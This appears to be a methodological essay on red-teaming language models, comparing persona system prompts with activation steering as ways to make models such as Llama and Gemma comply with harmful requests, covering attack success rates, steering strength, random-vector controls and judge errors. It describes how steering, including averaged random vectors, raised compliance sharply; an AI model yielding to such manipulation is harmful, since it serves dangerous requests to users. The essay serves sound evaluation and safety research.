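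A model may fail on some requests without any attack. Pres and colleagues argue that evaluators should always compare a steered model with the same model without steering, which may already show the behaviour. With a neutral prompt, Gemma-3-27B failed on 10.7% of the persona study's requests, or about 41 of 380. If it also fails on those 41 with a persona prompt and with a steering vector, they will count as shared successes, although neither method elicited them. The evaluator should set such requests aside before building the paired table.

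### Unequal strength can look like separate weaknesses

Suppose that prompting succeeds on 20 of the 200 requests and steering succeeds on 120, including the same 20. If we rank the requests from easiest to hardest, prompting succeeds on the first 20 and steering on the first 120, so a single scale of difficulty explains every result. The two lists of failures still look very different, because only 17% of the 120 failures are shared and kappa is about 0.14, close to chance.

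The relevant number is how many requests the weaker method alone succeeds on. Here that number is 0, so the 100 requests on which only steering succeeds show only that steering is stronger.

This number will rarely be exactly 0, because success depends partly on luck. Suppose steering succeeds on 90% of the easy half and 30% of the hard half, and prompting on 18% and 2%. The totals are still 120 and 20, and both methods still succeed more often on the same half. But we would expect only the prompt to succeed on about three requests (18 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.7 = 3.2). Three such requests would therefore not suggest a separate weakness, but 15 would be hard to explain by luck.

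An evaluator can check these requests by running each one many more times with both methods and raising the steering coefficient. If steering then succeeds, the model had no special resistance to it on that request.

Failure rates near 0% or 100% also hide differences. Steering with the Conscientious Cooperator vector produced failures on all 50 violent requests, so no prompt could have revealed a failure among them that steering missed. If a method almost never elicits failures, there are too few to show which requests or personas it affects most.

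### The same coefficient on different models

Li and colleagues used unit vectors and a coefficient of 1.0 on all four standard models. Gemma and Qwen3.5-27B failed about as often when steered toward the personas as they did with the neutral prompt. The vectors may have been too weak to affect these two models.

Whether a vector of length 1 is a large push depends on the length, or norm, of the activations it joins. Li and colleagues don't report norms, but their other measurements allow a rough estimate for Llama. The neutral system prompt moved the activations by an average distance of 1.74, with a cosine similarity of 0.983 between the old and new activations. If both have length L, then

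$$L = \frac{1.74}{\sqrt{2(1-0.983)}} \approx 9.4.$$

The same calculation for the neutral few-shot prompt gives 9.1. Each addition on Llama was therefore about a tenth as long as a typical activation, and the researchers made one at each of eight layers. Steering at a coefficient of 4.0 moved the activations by about 15 on average. If the distance is proportional to the coefficient, steering at 1.0 moved them by about 4, or roughly 40% of their length.

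There is no such estimate for Gemma-3-27B or the Qwen3.5 models, but norms can vary widely between other models. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) reports that activations in two older models, GPT-J and Pythia, were 4.8 to 20.1 times as long as those in a Llama model at the layers measured. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) matched steering strength across models with coefficients of 2 for Llama, 7 for a Qwen model and 60 for a compressed copy of it.

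Joad and colleagues needed a coefficient of 100 on Gemma-2-9B but only 2.5 on Llama-3-8B for a similar increase in refusals. If Gemma-3-27B differed from Llama by the same factor of 40, a coefficient of 1.0 on it would be equivalent to 0.025 on Llama, a tenth of the lowest coefficient that Li and colleagues tried. Gemma 3 is a newer and larger model, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how Gemma-3-27B could appear resistant to steering when the coefficient was too low to test it.

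Steering Qwen3.5-9B with the Competitive Achiever vector, by contrast, raised its ASR to 44.5%, so a coefficient of 1.0 was enough to affect that model, at least for some combinations of traits.

Researchers can avoid the problem by setting strength relative to the activation. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses

$$h' = h + c\,\lVert h\rVert\,\hat v,$$

so that c = 0.1 means a push one tenth as long as the activation at every layer and in every model. Its reason is that a fixed coefficient could be negligible in one place and overwhelming in another. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) makes the same correction.

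Some researchers use the average norm at a layer instead of each activation's own norm, so their results depend on which tokens they include. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) reports that the norm at the first position in Llama-3.1-8B peaks at 310 times the usual size. In a prompt of 100 tokens, one such token would raise the average to about four times the usual norm. Apart from such outliers, norms within a layer are fairly uniform. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reports standard deviations between about 2% and 13% of the mean in Llama-3.1-8B. Norms vary more in Gemma models, according to *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026), so the average is less reliable there.

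Matching the relative length of the steering vectors rules out the possibility that one model received almost no steering. The effect on behaviour can still differ, because models vary in how much they respond to a given direction.

### Disturbance and direction

Steering Llama towards either end of any trait raised the ASR above the unsteered baseline of 3.8%, so the vectors clearly had an effect, but it isn't clear how much of that effect came from the traits.

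Splitting each pair of results into two parts makes this easier to see. The mean of the two ASRs measures the vector's effect regardless of its sign, and half their difference measures how much the effect depends on the sign.

| Vector | ASR as named | ASR with the sign reversed | Mean | Half-difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High conscientiousness | 77.2% | 29.5% | 53.4% | 23.9 points |
| High openness | 81.0% | 40.7% | 60.9% | 20.2 |
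| High agreeableness | 72.3% | 45.3% | 58.8% | 13.5 |
| High extraversion | 48.0% | 62.5% | 55.3% | −7.3 |
| High neuroticism | 8.7% | 62.5% | 35.6% | −26.9 |
| Conscientious Cooperator | 81.8% | 73.0% | 77.4% | 4.4 |
| Calm Authority | 69.3% | 70.8% | 70.1% | −0.8 |

For the five single traits, the mean ASR across the two signs is about 49 points above the baseline, while half the difference between the signs averages about 18 points in size. This comparison slightly understates the effect of direction, because an ASR that starts at 3.8% has far more room to rise than to fall. In log-odds, which account for this, the part of the effect that doesn't depend on the sign is about four times as large as the part that does.

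The last two rows matter most for the study's main result. The Reckless Antagonist is the Cooperator with its sign reversed, and the Volatile Aggressor is the Calm Authority with its sign reversed. In both pairs, reversing the sign changed the result by less than 10 points. A vector for carelessness and hostility would also have produced nearly all of the Cooperator's rise from 3.8% to 81.8%, so calling this a danger of conscientious, agreeable personalities in particular is misleading.

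The direction of a steering vector does have some effect. Steering towards high neuroticism gave an attack success rate of only 8.7%, and *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* reports that some vectors lowered attack success by up to 50% while others raised it by up to 57%. If steering only disturbed the model, it would be unlikely to make it safer.

#### Random vectors

Korznikov and colleagues measured the effect of disturbance alone. They drew random directions, scaled them to a chosen fraction of the average activation norm, and added them at one layer to every token except special markers. They gave the steered models 100 harmful requests that all the models had refused without steering. Another language model judged the replies and counted incoherent ones as safe. People checked its judgments and found that 94% of the replies it had labelled harmful were harmful.

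With 1,000 random vectors at 0.75 times the average activation norm, Llama-3.1-8B complied in 4.6% of cases. Its score on a general knowledge test fell by less than one percentage point, so the vectors hadn't just broken the model. Qwen2.5-7B complied in 3.8% of cases at 0.5 times the norm. On a single request about bomb-making, Llama's rate reached 18% at twice the norm. Steering had the largest effect in the middle layers and a much smaller effect in late layers.

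The researchers also steered Llama with features from a sparse autoencoder, most of which represented harmless concepts. These features were about as effective as random vectors, or slightly more so. Of 1,000 features, 817 made Llama comply with at least one request, including one that represents "brand identity". The most effective feature worked on only 35 of the 100 requests, and a feature that worked on one kind of request was not much more likely to work on another. Two vectors can therefore produce different failures even when the method and strength are the same. Differences between a prompt and a vector should be compared with these differences between vectors.

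Random disturbance explains only a small part of the persona results. The 4.6% came from a push of 0.75 times the activation norm, probably larger than the persona vectors' total push of around 0.4, yet the persona vectors averaged 53% over both signs. Some of the gap may come from the judges, since Llama Guard labelled some incoherent replies unsafe. Steering eight layers instead of one may also do more damage. A random direction is also a partly weak control because it barely changes activations along the directions that the model uses most. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, as in Llama-3.1-8B, its cosine with any given direction is typically about 0.016. A trait vector built from real sentences may disturb those heavily used directions much more, with either sign.

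A fairer control would use the same layers, vector length and construction but an irrelevant contrast, such as British versus American spelling. Another control could use the same pairs of personality sentences but randomly swap which sentence in each pair counts as high in the trait. If such vectors gave ASRs near 50%, most of the steered failures on Llama would be unrelated to personality.

The study's neutral persona can't do this job, because steering adds no vector for it.

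### The persona study's own checks on strength

Li and colleagues anticipated the objection that steering was simply stronger, and made two checks on Llama.

The first was the test of five personas at five coefficients, in which the average ASR rose from 11.3% at 0.25 to 33.8% at 0.50, 54.8% at 1.0, 66.9% at 1.5 and 70.2% at 2.0. The same personas averaged about 21% as system prompts, so steering was weaker than prompting at the lowest coefficient. Yet the Cooperator's ASR was at least as high as low conscientiousness's at every coefficient, while under prompting low conscientiousness had the higher ASR.

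This rules out the explanation that the order changes only because strong steering pushes every persona towards the ceiling. But all five coefficients scale the same vectors, so anything unintended that the sentence pairs put into them is present every time. The researchers also didn't run random or irrelevant vectors at the same coefficients, so we can't tell whether the effects come from the vectors' specific directions or from disturbing the model in general.

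The second check, *matched-strength calibration*, tries to make the prompted and steered personalities equally pronounced. The researchers collected 1,400 replies to 50 everyday prompts, covering the low-conscientiousness, Cooperator, Dark Triad composite and neutral personas. A language model rated each reply on the Big Five traits, from −2 to 2 relative to a neutral assistant. A persona's strength was its average score on its target traits, with the sign reversed for traits meant to be low. The table gives the gap in strength between the steered and prompted versions.

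| Coefficient | Low conscientiousness | Conscientious Cooperator | Dark Triad composite | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.50 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| 0.50 | 1.52 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| 1.50 | 0.22 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.53 |

The average gap was smallest at a coefficient of 1.0, which they had already used in the main experiment. When they compared failure rates at that setting, they got essentially the same results as before. The check is useful because the table above shows that 1.0 was not obviously too high.

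The Cooperator, however, has the worst match of the three. Its gap at 1.0 is 0.41, and 0.75 would have given a closer match. The researchers report only the size of the gap, so readers can't tell whether the steered Cooperator was more or less conscientious and agreeable than the prompted one. If it was more so, the 81.8% comes from a stronger persona than the prompted one.

A larger problem is that Li and colleagues matched the personas on harmless prompts. A vector and a description could make a model equally tidy and kind when it plans someone's week, yet weaken its refusals by very different amounts. Matching the methods on overall ASR would be more useful for comparing which requests fail. By linear interpolation, the five steered personas would average 21%, the same as the prompted ones, at a coefficient of about 0.36. The paper doesn't report results at that setting, and it doesn't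 match strength on Gemma or the Qwen models, where the strength of steering is most in doubt.

They also checked two coefficients on the DeepSeek reasoning model, with two personas and four domains. For low conscientiousness, the ASR was 33.8% at a coefficient of 1.0, compared with 9.4% at 4.0 in the full experiment. The researchers suggest that too much steering can trigger refusals or garble the text. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a larger coefficient always makes a model more dangerous.

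### Why a crossing is stronger evidence than a gap

Psychologists met the same problem when they compared patients with healthy people. In 1973, Loren and Jean Chapman pointed out that people with schizophrenia score lower than healthy people on most mental tests, but by different amounts on different tests. A test that everyone finds easy or impossible shows little difference, while a reliable test of medium difficulty separates the groups well. Patients may therefore show a larger deficit on test A than on test B because A is better at separating the groups, even if they have no special impairment in what A measures. The Chapmans recommended matching the tests on this discriminating power before comparing deficits.

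Elicitation methods can also differ in strength. Suppose the log-odds of failure are −3 plus the pressure a persona puts on the model, and persona B applies twice as much pressure as persona A. With a weak method, A and B add 1 and 2, giving ASRs of 12% and 27%. With a method twice as strong, they add 2 and 4, giving ASRs of 27% and 73%. The gap grows from 15 points to 46 only because the method is stronger, but if that method is steering, the larger gap could be mistaken for a special weakness to steering with persona B.

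No increase in strength could put A above B in this example. If A is safer than B under one method and more dangerous under the other, a single ranking of the personas can't explain both results. Neuropsychologists use the same reasoning when they look for a *double dissociation*. For example, one patient may have poor short-term memory but learn new facts normally, while another has the opposite problem. A difference in difficulty alone can't explain both patterns, so researchers usually infer that the two tasks depend on partly separate processes.

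On Llama, the Cooperator and low conscientiousness show such a crossing, with the Cooperator far safer than low conscientiousness under prompting but far more dangerous under steering. This is much better evidence than steering's higher average ASR. The reasoning assumes that more pressure never makes failure less likely, which was not true on the DeepSeek model. On Llama, though, the order was the same at every coefficient, so overshooting probably doesn't explain the crossing.

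The crossing refutes the idea that each persona is equally dangerous whether it is prompted or steered. The conscientiousness vector may push the model harder than the written description does because of the sentence pairs used to build it. Both methods could still act on the same weakness. Evidence of separate weaknesses would require a crossing between requests, with the model failing more easily on some under prompting and on others under steering.

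#### Plotting one outcome against another

*State-trace analysis*, which the psychologist Donald Bamber introduced in 1979, is a more general test. The researcher plots one outcome against another, with one point per experimental condition. If a single underlying factor drives both outcomes, and both rise with it, all the points should lie on one rising curve. Unequal difficulty changes the shape of the curve but can't move a point off it.

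Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a pattern of this kind in fine-tuned models. They trained five models to give unsafe advice on one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often they also gave unsafe advice on others, such as do-it-yourself repairs. After a probit transformation, which stretches out rates near 0% and 100%, the results followed a straight line:

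$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{DIY}}) \approx a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{medical}}).$$

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Changing the strength of training, through the learning rate, the length of training or the amount of data, mostly moved a model along the line, which explained 97% of the variation for this pair of subjects. Changing which layers were trained gave a different line, with a slope of 0.63 for the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three.

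The same plot could compare prompting with steering. An evaluator would measure the ASR in two domains while varying the strength of each method. If the prompted and steered points fell on one curve, differences in strength alone could explain the results. Two separate curves would mean the methods differ in some other way. Mukherjee and colleagues also steered one of their models, but the slopes were noisy where few responses were unsafe, and they didn't test persona prompts.

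The persona study's domain averages allow a rough version of this test. On Llama, the ranking of the eight domains by ASR under system prompts has a correlation of 0.71 with the ranking under few-shot prompts, but only 0.21 with the ranking under steering. So system prompts and steering seem to work best in different domains on Llama. The correlation between these two methods is higher on the other two models with published domain averages, at 0.62 for Gemma and 0.76 for Qwen3.5-9B.

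But a single scale of pressure could still produce this reversal. From few-shot prompts to system prompts to steering, Llama's ASR rose from 6.0% to 15.3% to 31.2% for ethics and manipulation, and from 2.0% to 6.8% to 66.2% for bias. Ethics has the higher ASR under few-shot prompts and the lower one under steering, but the two rates rise together across the three methods. Llama may stop refusing more abruptly on bias as pressure increases, which would be another case of the Chapmans' problem of unequal discriminating power.

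Results for single personas fit the curve less well. For low conscientiousness, switching from the prompt to steering lowered failures on violent requests from 20 of 50 to 4, but raised failures on misinformation from 26 to 31. A single factor can't lower one and raise the other. But the rise of five requests could be chance, and two prompted personas differ in a similar way. The prompted Dark Triad composite failed on far fewer violent requests than prompted low conscientiousness (16% against 40%) and slightly more ethics requests (36.7% against 34.0%). Settling this would require results for individual requests at several strengths.

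### Search, broken text and judging errors

Two methods of equal strength will look unequal if the evaluator gives one of them more attempts. In the earlier example of 100 easy and 100 hard requests, each attempt succeeds 70% of the time on easy requests and 10% of the time on hard ones. Suppose the evaluator tries one prompt and five steering coefficients, and counts a steering success if any of the five works. If the attempts are independent, steering succeeds on nearly all the easy requests and 41% of the hard ones, and its ASR rises from 40% to about 70%. The number of requests on which only steering succeeds rises from 30 to about 67, while the number on which only the prompt succeeds falls from 30 to about 6.

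Searching for steering vectors that work can help even when the candidates are random. Korznikov and colleagues tested random vectors on one harmful request until they had 20 that worked, which usually took 100 to 500 tries, and averaged the 20 into a single vector. The averaged vector raised Falcon3-7B's compliance with other requests from 5.7% to 63.4%. It roughly doubled the rate on Llama-3.1-70B, to 50.4%, but reduced it on Qwen2.5-32B. Comparing this vector with one hand-written prompt would mainly compare search effort.

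Chouldechova and colleagues hold that two attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable probabilities. The success rate of one fixed attempt and the success rate of the best of five attempts do not meet this condition. Evaluators should count every wording, layer, coefficient and repeated sample they tried, including those tried before the final test.

Incoherent replies also distort the comparison, because researchers count them differently. For example, 100 steered replies might consist of 30 that are harmful and coherent, 30 refusals and 40 that are broken text, and a safety classifier might label 25 of the broken replies unsafe.

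- Counting everything that the classifier labels unsafe gives an ASR of 55%.
- Korznikov and colleagues' rule, which counts broken text as safe, gives 30%.
- Leaving out the broken replies gives 30 of 60, or 50%.

Mukherjee and colleagues exclude a test, and so would report no figure for it, if at least 25% of the replies are broken text. Prompted models rarely write broken text, so the rule for handling it affects steering results far more than prompting results. Studies can avoid choosing a rule by reporting coherent compliance, refusal and broken text separately.

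Judging errors can also differ between the methods. Suppose that the model really fails on 10% of requests with each method, and that the judge catches 90% of real failures. On ordinary prompted text it wrongly flags 2% of safe replies, but on odd-sounding steered text it flags 20%. The reported ASRs would be about 11% for prompting and 27% for steering. An evaluator who knows the error rates can recover the true figure p from the observed one q:

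$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f},$$

where s is the share of real failures that the judge catches and f the share of safe replies that it wrongly flags. For steering, (0.27 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20) gives 0.10, as it should.

The correction requires separate error rates for prompted and steered text. People labelled 100 replies for Li and colleagues, half produced with system prompts and half with steering, but the paper gives no error rates for either half. Each pair of their three automated judges agreed moderately well, with kappas of 0.61 to 0.72.

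Failures that the judge misses are a particular problem when counting the requests on which only the weaker method succeeds. If prompting and steering both succeed on 20 requests and the judge misses 10% of the steered failures, about two of the 20 will look like failures that only the prompt found. Because this group is so small, someone should read every reply in it.

### A design that meets these objections

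An evaluator could begin with 400 harmful requests, remove those that the model answers without any attack, and randomly divide the rest into a calibration set and a test set. They would do all tuning on the calibration set. They would also record a measure of each request's difficulty that uses neither method, such as how often several unrelated attacks succeed with that request on other models.

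Researchers would then write a milder and a stronger version of each persona prompt, and build two versions of each steering vector, each from a different half of the sentence pairs. As controls, they would use random vectors and vectors built from irrelevant contrasts, with the same length as the persona vectors and applied at the same layers. They would both add and subtract each vector, at strengths set as fractions of the activation norm.

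The evaluator would try the same number of settings for each method on the calibration set, then choose the settings that give both methods the same ASR, perhaps 20% and then 40%. Even at the same ASR, each method could find failures that the other misses. On some models, steering might make the text incoherent before it reaches 20%. That would be a much clearer finding about those models than a low ASR at an arbitrary coefficient.

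The evaluator would sample ten replies from each method for every request in the test set. Judges who don't know which method produced a reply would classify it as coherent compliance, refusal or broken text, and people would check a subset of each method's replies to estimate the judges' error rates. The evaluator would then compute the odds ratio between prompting and steering within groups of requests of similar difficulty, and compare it with the odds ratios between the two prompt wordings and between the two vectors.

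Finally, they would look for requests that cross over, for instance some that fail in at least eight of ten samples with the prompt and at most one with steering, and others with the reverse pattern. Extreme cases picked from a long list will include some that arose by chance, so they would retest these requests with fresh samples, the second wording, the second vector and a range of steering strengths. If the crossings persisted in both directions, and the control vectors didn't also produce them, neither difficulty nor strength could explain the difference.
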